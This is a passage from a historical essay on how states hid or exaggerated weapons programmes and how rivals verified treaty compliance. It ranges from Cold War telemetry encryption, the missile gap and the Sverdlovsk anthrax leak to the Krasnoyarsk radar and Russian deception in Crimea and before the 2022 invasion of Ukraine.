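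In both cases the accused side denied any breach and then changed what it was doing. The non-concealment rule helped because each side could complain about the cover itself without having to prove what was underneath. The State Department reported that Soviet concealment around strategic weapons had increased substantially during 1974, though never enough to prevent verification. The Americans raised this with the Soviets, and by early 1975 the concealment no longer seemed to be expanding, though this doesn't prove that the complaint caused the change.

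### Encrypted telemetry

Radio signals were harder to protect with such a rule. A missile on a test flight radios measurements of its performance, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground. Telemetry usually fills 40 to 60 channels, which the other side can intercept. The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986) describes it as one of the Americans' few sources of detailed technical information about Soviet weapons. From the mid-1970s the Soviets encoded some of the channels.

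The Americans wanted to restrict this but were reluctant to say so, because complaining about the loss of a signal would confirm that they had been recording it. For several years, under Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter, Washington forbade its negotiators to mention telemetry, even while they were trying to limit "deliberate concealment measures". They could discuss it only after a Soviet negotiator used the word first.

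Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979. It allowed each side one new type of land-based intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if it differed from an existing one by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly the weight of its payload). A satellite photograph can't show what a missile weighs. An American official quoted in *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass* warned that launch-weight and throw-weight would be hard to calculate if encryption hid the data on fuel flow. He also said the Soviet code was almost impossible to break.

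American negotiators thought the Soviets would never accept a ban on all encoding, so they didn't propose one. They could have listed the data that had to stay readable, but the list would have told the Soviets what the Americans relied on. The final text allows encryption except when it "impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty". Graybeal defended this kind of vagueness because he thought a precise definition of concealment would have made it harder to challenge new practices and would have endangered intelligence sources.

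The Americans tried to make the rule clearer by pointing to particular tests. On 23 December 1978, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that a practice used in a test on 29 July would impede verification. *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* reports that Gromyko did not contradict him. The Americans also warned Moscow about encoding data from a test on 21 December, according to *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data*. Objecting to a whole flight gave away less than naming the channels the Americans could no longer read. But Gromyko's silence was weak evidence of agreement, and the Soviets still didn't know exactly what they had to leave uncoded.

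One of the American negotiators, interviewed for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, called the arrangement a "Catch 22". The Soviets promised not to encrypt information that the treaty's provisions covered, but they refused to let those provisions cover what the Americans wanted to monitor.

The Soviets reportedly encrypted much more from about 1981. Ralph Earle, who had led the American delegation at the end of the SALT II talks, thought they did so because Washington had made it clear that it would not ratify the treaty, though he called this his "subjective view". President Reagan's government decided in January 1984 that the encryption violated SALT II. Reagan's *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* repeated the finding in February 1985, along with others, such as one on the radar at Krasnoyarsk. The Soviets insisted that their encryption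 was within the permitted range. American officials conceded that deciding when encryption went too far was a "judgment call".

The dispute became more serious because of a missile the Americans called the SS-25. They said its throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the older SS-13's, which made it a second new type and a violation. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, head of the Soviet General Staff, answered that the Americans had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight and overestimated the SS-25's. The Soviets wouldn't disclose the specifications, and American officials said the SS-25's tests were the most extensively encrypted. This secrecy is suspicious, but a state may also encrypt the tests of its newest missile for ordinary military reasons.

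Gertz (1985), in *Soviet Test Coding Stymies U.S. Monitoring Efforts*, drew on a secret American report to describe an exchange in the Geneva commission. When the Americans complained about the encoding, a Soviet official asked them to specify what information they could not pick up. They refused, because the answer would have shown the limits of their equipment. The Soviets would have needed the answer if they really wanted to comply, since they couldn't avoid impeding verification without knowing what it required, but they could also have used it to learn which data they could safely hide.

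Gertz also interviewed Angelo Codevilla, an intelligence expert at the Hoover Institution, who complained that the United States had built its systems without asking what the Soviets would do once they knew about them. Codevilla worried about false information as well as missing information, because a state that knows someone is listening can choose what to send. The complaint about telemetry was about denial, though, and Soviet engineers needed accurate readings from their own missiles.

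### What India learned in 1995

The Soviets asked the Americans to reveal the limits of their sensors, whereas India learned about American satellites because the United States used their images to put pressure on it. In late 1995 the satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. American officials confronted the Indian government with the evidence, and India did not test. American intelligence gave no warning before India exploded three nuclear devices at Pokhran on 11 May 1998. India tested two more on 13 May.

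Clark (2021) describes how the Indians avoided the signs that American analysts were watching for. They worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its previous parking places by dawn, so that an analyst who only compared each morning's photograph with the last, the habit Heuer had warned about, would see no change. They covered the evidence of the shafts with netting and hid the cables with sand and local plants. Expecting the Americans to be listening, they also used code words on the range's communications, calling one shaft "White House" and another "Taj Mahal". Scientists travelled in small groups under false names and said they were going to a conference or seminar.

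The concealment wasn't perfect. Clear signs of the test appeared late the Sunday night before, but none of the imagery analysts responsible for India were on alert. American satellites took more pictures than the analysts could study promptly.

The CIA's director, George Tenet, asked Admiral David Jeremiah to review the failure. Tenet released the main conclusions three weeks after the first explosions and admitted, "We did not get it right. Period." (*Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, 1998). Jeremiah told reporters that intelligence officers and policymakers had both wrongly assumed that India's new governing party, the BJP, would weigh the costs of a test as Americans would, although it had campaigned on making India a nuclear power. Smith made much the same criticism of the analysts who had assessed Khrushchev's plans for Cuba.

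It is therefore hard to say how much the 1995 revelation helped India. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* cites a newspaper report that the United States "may have helped" India to hide its activity. This is plausible, because the Indians had seen which activities gave them away. But they could have worked out much of this without help, since satellite orbits are predictable and cameras obviously capture less at night. Jeremiah's finding also suggests that even a less careful effort might have surprised the Americans, because few of them expected a test.

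The revelation may also have been worth the harm it did, because a government can't change anyone's behaviour with evidence it never uses. If the revelation helped to stop a test in 1995, it gained the United States more than two years.

### Confronting a violator without teaching him

Graybeal told the senators that the United States could always "lay the pictures on the table", as it had in 1962, but had not yet needed to under SALT I. Kennedy had good reasons to publish his photographs of Cuba. He needed to win one urgent dispute, and the Soviets already knew what a U-2 could do. In 1995 the Americans were dealing with a government that could wait, improve its concealment and try again.

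Secrecy also has drawbacks. Graybeal wanted the American public to trust that its government could catch violations, but he wanted the Soviets to remain unsure how it did so. He gave priority to protecting the sources because he thought Soviet uncertainty was "one of the best deterrents to possible Soviet cheating". A cheat who doesn't know what the other side can see has to hide everything, which costs money, delays the programme and may make the weapon less reliable. Government documents collected by Richelson show that officials also disagreed about whether to admit that reconnaissance satellites existed. Some thought a degree of openness would make the satellites more legitimate, while others worried about security and the Soviet reaction.

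But being uncertain about a known sensor is different from not knowing it exists. The Soviets apparently didn't know there was anything to hide from before they bought the KH-11 manual, so the satellite took good photographs but could not deter them.

A government can sometimes raise a suspicion without showing its evidence. In 1973 and 1974 the Americans saw signs that the Soviets were using the radar of the SA-5 air defence system to track ballistic missiles, which might have been a step towards a banned missile defence. When the Americans asked about it in the Geneva commission, the Soviets denied testing the radar for that purpose, but the activity stopped soon afterwards. Graybeal cited this as an example of resolving an issue without revealing sources. It probably was, although activity can also appear to stop, at least for a while, when a complaint leads a violator to hide it better.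 The Americans kept watching for other changes that a missile defence would have required, and saw none.

Another solution is for the accused side to supply the evidence. When the Soviets questioned whether the Americans had properly dismantled a missile defence site at Malmstrom in Montana, the Americans showed them photographs of the site before and after the work. This revealed nothing about either side's satellites. The two countries eventually handled telemetry in a similar way. Under an annex to the New START treaty of 2010, published by the Defense Department, the side that launches a missile provides telemetry recordings, the equipment to play them back and training in its use. Neither side then has to explain which signals it can intercept, and each can still compare the recordings with what it has collected.

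## Hiding and exaggerating weapons programmes in peacetime

The Soviets needed to hide their missiles in Cuba for only a few months. A peacetime weapons programme can last for decades and employ tens of thousands of people, which gives the other side far more chances to notice it. A government that is behind in an arms race may also want its programme to look larger than it is. American intelligence greatly overestimated Soviet bomber and long-range missile forces in the 1950s, and it missed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme in the 1970s and 1980s. It did better with a large radar that the Soviets built in Siberia in breach of a treaty.

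### The bomber gap

The Soviet Union showed one example of a new four-engine jet bomber, later known in the West as the Bison, at its 1954 May Day parade. In April 1955, American observers saw as many as ten flying in formation at rehearsals for the next parade. The National Security Archive's *NSC Briefing* (1955), a declassified paper for the President's National Security Council, concluded that the programme was "substantially more advanced" than the Americans had estimated. They had expected series production to start in the third quarter of 1955, with only 50 bombers in service by mid-1957.

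In July, at an air show at Tushino airfield in Moscow, ten M-4 Bison bombers flew past the stands, turned round out of sight and flew past again with eight others. Western observers counted 28 aircraft, although there were at most 18. American analysts then projected that the Soviets would have 800 by 1960. The Soviets built about 93 in total, according to *The M-4 Bison*, an article by the aviation company MiGFlug.

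Arms Control Wonk's *The Bomber Gap* (2012) calls such displays "creative deterrence", a cheap way of looking stronger than you are. MiGFlug notes that people still disagree about whether Moscow planned the illusion or Western analysts misled themselves. The trick at Tushino can't have started the error, because the Americans had already raised their estimate in April after seeing ten aircraft that really were flying together. They could reasonably infer that production had begun early. The larger mistake was to project years of output from a few aircraft at a parade.

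The American U-2 aircraft first flew over the Soviet Union in the summer of 1956. According to the Cold War Museum's *The Impact of U.S. Aerial Reconnaissance during the Early Cold War (1947-1962)*, the plane's cameras found no Bisons at any of the nine long-range bomber bases they photographed between 20 June and 10 July. The bombers could have been at other bases, but their absence from these nine was hard to reconcile with a force growing towards 800. President Eisenhower's government was confident enough to refuse the Air Force's requests for more B-52 bombers to catch up. It couldn't tell the public why without revealing the U-2, so the controversy continued after the CIA had begun to lower its figures.

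### The missile gap

In August 1957 TASS truthfully announced that the Soviet Union had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile, and within weeks the Soviets launched the first two artificial satellites. An internal CIA history (1975) traces the "missile gap" dispute to the estimate that American agencies wrote in response. The agencies judged that the missile's test programme had "an extremely high priority" and suggested that it might be a crash effort.

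The Americans now knew that the Soviets had a working missile, but not how many they would deploy. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the numbers of missiles on launchers that the agencies had forecast the year before:

| Agency | Mid-1961 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| CIA | 150 | 400 |
| Air Force | 200 | 700 |

The agencies had largely the same evidence, but their forecasts for mid-1961 differed fourfold, so the evidence did little to constrain them. The highest forecast came from the service with the most to gain from it, and self-interest may have influenced the figure.

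There were already signs that the forecasts were too high. In April 1960 a small group of specialists from several agencies reported that the Soviets had only one operational site for these missiles, the test range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. Under the current estimate, 35 missiles would be on launchers by the middle of that year. Officials responded by setting up a permanent group to search every possible location. This was sensible because one good photograph can prove that a launcher exists, but only a complete search can show that there are no others.

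Corona, the first American series of photographic satellites, made such a search possible. *Missile gap*, an encyclopedia article, describes how Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, and his deputy Roswell Gilpatric examined its photographs themselves in January 1961. The launchers for the Soviet R-7 missile were large and should have been easy to see, but the photographs showed none. That summer the Americans also had reports from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer spying for them and the British. He said the Soviets were having difficulties with long-range missiles and lacked bombers on alert. According to Weapons and Warfare, his reports had little immediate effect, because they contradicted what analysts expected and nobody was yet sure he was reliable.

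In September the agencies conceded that they had overestimated the Soviet missile force that directly threatened the United States. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces their new estimate, which put that force at 10 to 25 launchers and called this a "sharp downward revision". The new information strongly supported their earlier estimate of medium-range missiles.

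American agencies had considered that the Soviets might be fooling them, and had written a joint estimate on the subject, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957). But the missile gap needed little active deception. The Soviets truthfully announced a few impressive achievements, and secrecy kept the Americans from finding out how little lay behind them. The exaggeration depended on denial, and it stopped working once the Americans could photograph the bases and launch sites.

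### A civilian cover for biological weapons

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a convention banning biological weapons. At about the same time it began a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a 2012 history by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of their book in Strategic Studies Quarterly, says the programme lasted 65 years and involved 65,000 scientists, engineers and support staff, many of them in civilian research centres and ministries.

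The expansion relied on Biopreparat, which the Soviets set up in the 1970s and presented as a civilian organisation. According to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, Biopreparat's real task was to manage a secret programme, code-named Ferment, to genetically engineer new strains of disease-causing organisms. The cover story was plausible because civilian laboratories also grow dangerous bacteria, for example to make vaccines. The convention also allowed defensive research, so even a military laboratory working with anthrax might have been legal.

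American deception may have made the Soviet biological weapons programme larger. The United States ended its own programme in 1969, but American intelligence spread false stories that it was continuing in secret. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas think these stories led the Soviets to produce more anthrax. If they are right, the United States was worse off because the Soviets believed the stories.

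### The outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, more than sixty people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city of 1.2 million in the Urals. Most had lived or worked south of Compound 19, a military microbiology facility. Soviet journals later said that people had fallen ill from eating infected meat or handling sick animals.

Western governments heard about the outbreak only in the autumn, from émigrés. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, describe how in October a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported a germ accident, and added details early in 1980. American analysts then went back to satellite images and radio intercepts from the spring, which their agencies had collected without recognising what they meant. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit by the Soviet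 defence minister.

The émigré reports were right about anthrax and the military facility but wrong about much else, including an explosion and about a thousand deaths. The CIA already suspected that the city had a biological warfare installation, but in October 1979 it still thought there was too little evidence to blame the installation for the deaths.

By early 1980 most American agencies saw a "high probability" that the Soviets had an active biological warfare programme there. The State Department's *Intelligence Assessment* records that the department disagreed. The department accepted that the accident had involved stocks of a biological weapon, but did not think there was enough evidence of current production. The distinction was fair, because the stocks could have been left over from before the convention.

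The tainted-meat story was a good cover because much of it was true. Anthrax had been present in the region's livestock since before 1917, and some animals south of the city did die of it that April. Officials put up posters about uninspected meat, confiscated it at checkpoints and burned it. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* says that the Soviet military did not tell even the local health authorities what had happened. Many of the people taking these precautions therefore probably believed the story, and their work made it more convincing. The secrecy may also have caused deaths, because the doctors didn't know what they were treating.

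### Scientists and the meat story

The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to examine its evidence. He doubted that a leak had caused the deaths. The reports came mostly second-hand from Soviet doctors, and an American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 had noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that a leak could have come from permitted defensive research.

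American analysts thought that inhaled anthrax would kill within days, but people had kept dying for nearly two months. The analysts therefore supposed that the early victims had breathed in spores and the later ones had eaten contaminated meat. Meselson had good reason to question this explanation, because he saw no evidence of intestinal anthrax in the reports. Researchers later rediscovered work from the 1950s showing that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness, so contaminated meat was not needed to explain the later deaths.

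The agencies also lost credibility over the American government's claim in the early 1980s that Soviet allies in Southeast Asia were attacking people with a toxin called "yellow rain". Investigators, including Meselson, found the claim unsubstantiated. Wampler and Blanton think the episode probably strengthened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk. The Soviets benefited from a loss of credibility they hadn't caused, much as they had when refugees sent false reports of missiles in Cuba.

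In 1986 Meselson discussed the outbreak with Soviet doctors in Moscow. He told American officials that the Soviet account "seemed to hang together", though he wanted to check it further. The State Department complained that he hadn't asked the doctors tough questions. Two of the doctors came to the United States in 1988 and described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal and 17 affecting the skin. Meselson called their account "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax. In 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet account.

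The CIA remained unconvinced. It noted in 1988 that the Soviets explained the large number of male victims by claiming that the man of the house always got the biggest portion of meat. The agency was right to reject the meat story, although its own account was partly wrong. Meselson misjudged the story but kept asking to investigate in Sverdlovsk, which the Soviets refused to allow for years.

### Pasechnik and the argument in the Kremlin

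Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in late October 1989. He told the British how large the organisation was and that it was developing genetically engineered organisms. The journalist David Hoffman later obtained Soviet papers on how the leadership reacted. His *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) shows that officials decided in December to keep up the story that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes.

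In January 1990 the Soviet foreign ministry drafted a proposal to tell the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation and to exchange some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict all earlier statements that the Soviet Union had never had biological weapons. The foreign ministry withdrew the wording the next day. Years of denials had made the cover story harder to abandon, because even a small admission would have exposed them as lies.

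The British and American ambassadors protested privately in May. Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry for the Politburo, then sent Mikhail Gorbachev a memo that Hoffman calls a "very selective" history of the programme. Hoffman concludes from it that Soviet officials were lying to each other and to their own president as well as to the world. In August, Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, took talking points to a meeting with his American counterpart, James Baker. The talking points, translated in the National Security Archive's *Biological weapons*, include the sentence "We have no biological weapons".

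British and American experts visited some of the sites in January 1991. They left more suspicious, but the Soviets continued to deny everything. The public heard little of this at the time. Zilinskas notes that no newspaper identified Pasechnik until 1994.

Boris Yeltsin broke with the official story after he became leader of an independent Russia. He had been the Communist Party chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him. In February 1992 he told President Bush privately that an accident at a biological warfare installation had caused the outbreak, and in May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted a military cause. But the head of his own committee on biological and chemical disarmament soon expressed doubt. In August, according to The Spectator (1993), the British and American foreign ministers wrote to their Russian counterpart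 that they were still "very concerned" about parts of the programme.

### The wind on 2 April 1979

Meselson finally got to Sverdlovsk in June 1992 with a team of American and Russian scientists, and returned the next year. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) explains how the team traced the source without the hospital records, which local medical officials said the KGB had confiscated. They used a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the families. They also interviewed relatives and survivors, read gravestones, and used local pathologists' autopsy notes. The pathologists' evidence showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

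The team then worked out where patients had been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 whose home and workplace they knew, 57 had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three others lived in the strip. Five patients who lived and worked well away from it had attended military reserve classes, which began on Monday 2 April, at the base next to Compound 19. Six villages where livestock died of anthrax lay farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

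Airport weather records date the leak to 2 April, the only day between the reservists' arrival and the first illness when the wind blew along the strip. It seldom did so again that month. This supports the case for a leak, because a single day's wind explains both the human and the animal deaths, though one critic treated it as evidence against one. Contaminated meat doesn't explain why the victims lay along a straight line.

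Meselson told a reporter that the study was "definitive proof", according to The Moscow Times' *Anthrax probe points to military lab*. The study was very strong evidence of where the anthrax had come from, but it did not establish what Compound 19 had been doing with it. The best clue was the amount released, because a small quantity could have come from defensive research, while a large one would suggest production.

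The team estimated the size of the release from deaths at a pipe workshop 2.8 kilometres downwind, where the anthrax killed about 2 percent of the workers. In their model of the cloud, a person there inhaled roughly two of every billion spores released. If 8,000 spores would kill half of the people exposed, and susceptibility varied as much as it did in one large experiment on monkeys, nine spores each would be enough to kill 2 percent. The release would then have contained about 4 billion spores, weighing a few milligrams. Using other monkey data and assuming that everyone was equally susceptible gave an estimate 150 times larger, or nearly a gram.

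American intelligence had estimated up to 10 kilograms of spores, more than ten thousand times the highest figure in Meselson's study. William Patrick, who had worked on biological weapons for the US Army, said that he and other experts "hooted" at Meselson's numbers. The disagreement was mainly about how many spores it takes to kill someone, so better maps or photographs couldn't have settled it.

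After defecting, Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former first deputy chief, said that Compound 19 had been producing anthrax on an industrial scale. He told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. The site belonged to the military rather than to Biopreparat, so Alibek may have been repeating what colleagues told him. But his account fits the map of victims and explains why witnesses had not seen an explosion.

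The Russian defence ministry still disputed all this in 1998. Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general responsible for biological defence, argued that a leak couldn't have made people ill 50 kilometres away while nobody fell ill on the base. But the victims at that distance were sheep and a cow, and the Russian government's own list of the dead included five residents of Compound 19.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

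In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar under construction in central Siberia, near the village of Abalakovo and the city of Krasnoyarsk. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The Soviets said it was a station for tracking satellites, which would have been legal.

The American photo interpreters had good reason to disbelieve them. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) compared the new radar with known ones. Its receiver building was 95 metres long and would apparently be 86 metres high, the same as the receivers at three Soviet early-warning stations. The radar was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced northeast across Siberia, filling a gap in Soviet warning of a missile attack.

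The tilt of the antennas also suggested that the station was built for early warning rather than for tracking satellites. Both leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of other early-warning radars, which watch for missiles coming over the horizon. An older Soviet radar used mainly to track satellites had antennas at 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees, so that it could follow an object across the whole sky. According to Gertz, in *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation*, a secret American report found that the station could not track space launches at all.

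Analysts could thus refute the cover story from outside, but they disagreed about what the Soviets intended. The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986) reported that CIA officials thought the radar could give early warning, while the Defense Department stressed that it might become part of a nationwide missile defence. Soviet documents support the CIA's view. In *The Glasnost tours* (2010), Hoffman writes that a CIA study of June 1986 correctly explained that the Soviets wanted to close a gap in their warning system. They chose an illegal site because it was cheaper and close to transport.

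Some Soviet officials admitted the violation privately. Vitaly Katayev, who worked on military matters for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in a December 1986 note that the radar "indeed contradicts" the treaty because it pointed towards the country's interior (Katayev, 1986). He added that the Americans had repeatedly heard the space-tracking explanation and disputed it.

The secret became harder to keep in 1987. The Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1987) reported that in April a defence magazine had published a commercial satellite photograph that appeared to support the American charge. In September the physicist Yevgeny Velikhov, who wanted more openness about Soviet weapons, brought members of the US Congress and journalists to the site, where they took more than a thousand photographs.

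Soviet leaders spent the next two years bargaining. The National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, a memo of 21 November 1987, proposed stopping work on the radar if the Americans stopped work on theirs in Britain and held talks about that radar and another in Greenland, both of which the Soviets thought also broke the treaty. The Soviets later gave their own station to the Academy of Sciences and, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, offered to turn it into an international space centre. The Americans insisted that they dismantle it and refused to conclude new agreements on strategic weapons while it stood.

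In October 1989 Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation" of the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. He claimed that the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 memo. The memo shows that he had known for almost two years exactly what the Americans were alleging, although it doesn't admit a violation.

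### Finding a site and knowing its purpose

Size and appearance partly explain these different outcomes. Bombers, missile launchers and radars are large and hard to mistake for anything else, while a laboratory can look like any other laboratory. Compound 19 was never hidden from satellites. But size alone didn't expose the radar quickly, since photo interpreters calculated that the Soviets had been building it for two to two and a half years before anyone noticed.

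A large and visible site can also mislead. In 1985 the Pentagon claimed that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers that could attack satellites, and published a drawing of one firing from a domed building at the Sary Shagan test range. In February 1987 Velikhov proposed inviting Americans to see the site. Central Committee staff objected that the visitors would realise how old the equipment was, and the committee refused. When American scientists visited in July 1989, they found lasers about as powerful as those that Western factories could buy. As in the 1950s, the Americans had overestimated a programme whose weakness the Soviets were hiding.

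Whether the features that separate a forbidden use from a permitted one are visible from outside seems to matter more. A radar's position, direction and tilt limit what it can do, and the treaty's rule depended mostly on position and direction. A photograph of a building doesn't show the power of the laser inside. Compliance with the biological weapons convention was even harder to check, because whether work with anthrax was allowed depended on its purpose and scale. Computing sites raise a similar problem, since the same building can house many kinds of work.

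Insiders could describe what went on inside the buildings. Pasechnik revealed the purpose of institutes that had been explained as civilian, and Alibek gave a cause for the outbreak. After Kazakhstan became independent, Americans could also visit Stepnogorsk, a plant that could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days. Wampler and Blanton write that the United States had not known the full extent of the operation there until then, and that the American accusations of the 1980s had understated the Soviet programme.

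But insiders can come forward late or be mistaken, and they may not know much about work outside their own institute. Pasechnik defected more than a decade after the Soviets created Biopreparat. Yeltsin, who had governed the region around Compound 19, believed that the authorities had ended its weapons work, when they had only moved it elsewhere. Penkovsky's reports needed satellite photographs to confirm them, but Pasechnik's account was harder to confirm, because a photograph of one of his institutes would have fitted the civilian explanation equally well.

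## Deception under constant observation: Crimea and the war in Ukraine

By 2014 anyone could buy satellite photographs of a kind that only governments had during the Cold War, and a bystander could film a convoy and post the video within minutes. Russia and Ukraine later used large numbers of drones in their war. Some analysts think an army can no longer prepare a large operation unnoticed. The war partly supports this view, but several times one side saw much of the other's preparations and still misjudged them.

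### Crimea, 2014

Russia took Crimea from Ukraine in less than four weeks. Its Black Sea Fleet already had a base there, at Sevastopol. In Kyiv, an interim government had just replaced President Viktor Yanukovych, who had fled after months of protests. *The Art of Deception Revisited*, an article in a Dutch military journal, dates Vladimir Putin's decision to annex the peninsula to 7 a.m. on 23 February, after an all-night meeting with his defence and intelligence chiefs.

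Three days later Putin ordered a surprise inspection of 150,000 troops in western and central Russia. *Lessons from Russia's Operations in Crimea and Eastern Ukraine*, a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explains that this made a good cover story because the defence minister had often ordered such inspections since 2013 and another one was not alarming. About 40 transport aircraft left a base on the Volga, and many of them took troops to Anapa, just east of Crimea. War on the Rocks adds that the exercise distracted the Ukrainian government and Western intelligence agencies while other units moved quietly to Sevastopol.

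On 27 February about 50 special forces soldiers, posing as a local militia, seized the Crimean parliament while the building's security cameras filmed them. Soldiers in green uniforms without insignia then took the main airport and surrounded Ukrainian bases. On 4 March a journalist told Putin that their uniforms looked Russian. According to the transcript in Scoop's *Putin answered journalists' questions on Ukraine situation* (2014), he replied that anyone could buy such a uniform in a shop and that the men were "local self-defence units". On 17 April, a month after the annexation, he admitted that they were Russian troops, DW reported.

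*The Art of Deception Revisited* says it took a few weeks to discover who the soldiers were. That estimate seems too long. Ukraine's leaders already knew on 28 February that Russian forces were operating in Crimea, and by 3 March a Finnish military magazine had recognised equipment that only Russia's armed forces used. The Ukrainians didn't know what the soldiers were there to do. Notes of the leaders' meeting on 28 February, used in the RAND study, show that many of them feared giving Russia an excuse to invade, as they thought Georgia had done in 2008. Almost none would commit to a military response. Western officials thought Putin might be looking for a way out of the crisis, and they urged caution. About a week into the operation, Ukraine had lost effective command of its units on the peninsula.

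The denials were therefore useful even though many people disbelieved them, because they left open the possibility that Russia would stop. They would also have let Putin withdraw without admitting defeat. His intentions may have been hard to read partly because they weren't settled. The Crimean parliament first set a referendum for 25 May, then moved it to 30 March and finally to 16 March. According to the RAND study, Moscow may at first have considered leaving Crimea's status unresolved. This is hard to reconcile with a firm decision on 23 February.

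It is also unclear how much the delay harmed Ukraine. It had between 15,000 and 22,000 troops in Crimea, depending on the source, but its defence minister thought only 1,500 to 2,000 of them would fight the Russians if ordered to. Much of the population regarded the Russian fleet as friendly. According to the RAND study, a faster response might not have worked.

*A Little Masquerade* argues that the aim of maskirovka has shifted since the Second World War from creating surprise to creating uncertainty and paralysis. Crimea fits this description, but Daniel and Herbig had already described deception by ambiguity in 1980, and the RAND study calls Crimea a fairly traditional covert operation. PONARS Eurasia's *Negotiation in a Stealth Conflict* points out that the ambiguity also led NATO, unsure what Russia would do next, to take measures that left Russia strategically worse off than before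 the crisis.

### The warning of 2021–22

Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 but didn't attack. It began massing them again that autumn. In *'Something Was Badly Wrong'*, a collection of officials' recollections reposted on cynews.cc, General Paul Nakasone, then head of the US National Security Agency, says he was convinced by 11 October that Russia would invade.

The American government then published much more of its intelligence than it usually does. *Operation Overshare* (Harper's, 2022) reports that in early December officials gave the Washington Post satellite photographs of Russian forces moving towards the border and into Crimea. *Russia, Ukraine, and the Future Use of Strategic Intelligence* (Huminski, 2023) quotes an official who said that month that Russia planned to attack early in 2022 with 100 battalion groups and an estimated 175,000 personnel. Later disclosures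 described things photographs could not show, including a Russian plan to fake a video as a pretext for war and intercepted conversations in which Russian officials worried that an invasion would be harder and costlier than Putin realised.

Russia again used exercises as a cover story and again issued denials. On 17 February 2022, a week before Russia invaded, the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, told the UN Security Council that more than 150,000 troops stood near Ukraine and would attack within days. He said that Russia would first manufacture a pretext, perhaps a violent event or an outrageous accusation against Ukraine (Axios, *Blinken lays out Putin's playbook for Ukraine invasion at UN hearing*, 2022). Russia claimed to be withdrawing troops, but Blinken said that the Americans saw no sign of it (CBS News, 2022). According to a United Nations summary of the meeting, Russia objected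 to "speculation" about an invasion that it had firmly and repeatedly denied.

Russia had failed to hide its forces. Huminski notes that outsiders could check the American claims about troop movements against commercial satellite images, Russian soldiers' online posts and, reportedly, their profiles on dating apps. But none of this could show whether Putin meant to attack or only to threaten. The best evidence of his intentions came from secret sources, and the Americans would not show the raw reports to many of their European allies.

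Germany and France were therefore asked to trust a service that had been wrong about Iraq in 2003, and their own services probably had less access to the Kremlin. The spring build-up also made another false alarm seem likely. Karen Pierce, then Britain's ambassador in Washington, recalls that a few British officials briefly took the new build-up for sabre-rattling. RUSI's *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal* notes that critics accused the Americans of crying wolf as the warnings multiplied. In Kyiv, President Volodymyr Zelensky complained in late January that such talk was causing panic and harming the economy.

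General Thierry Burkhard, the French chief of defence staff, told Le Monde after the invasion that his country's intelligence services had doubted it would happen partly because they thought conquering Ukraine would cost Russia too much and that Russia had other options. Kent's staff had reasoned similarly about Khrushchev in 1962. The French were right about the cost. The intercepts suggest that some Russian officials agreed with them, but Putin evidently did not.

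### What Russia did hide

The Ukrainians had also misjudged where the main attack would come. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues write in a November 2022 study published by RUSI, a British defence institute, that Russian deception kept Ukrainian forces away from Kyiv and that the Russians outnumbered them twelve to one north of the city. Zabrodskyi is a Ukrainian general and the study relies on Ukrainian military data, so it is well informed but not independent.

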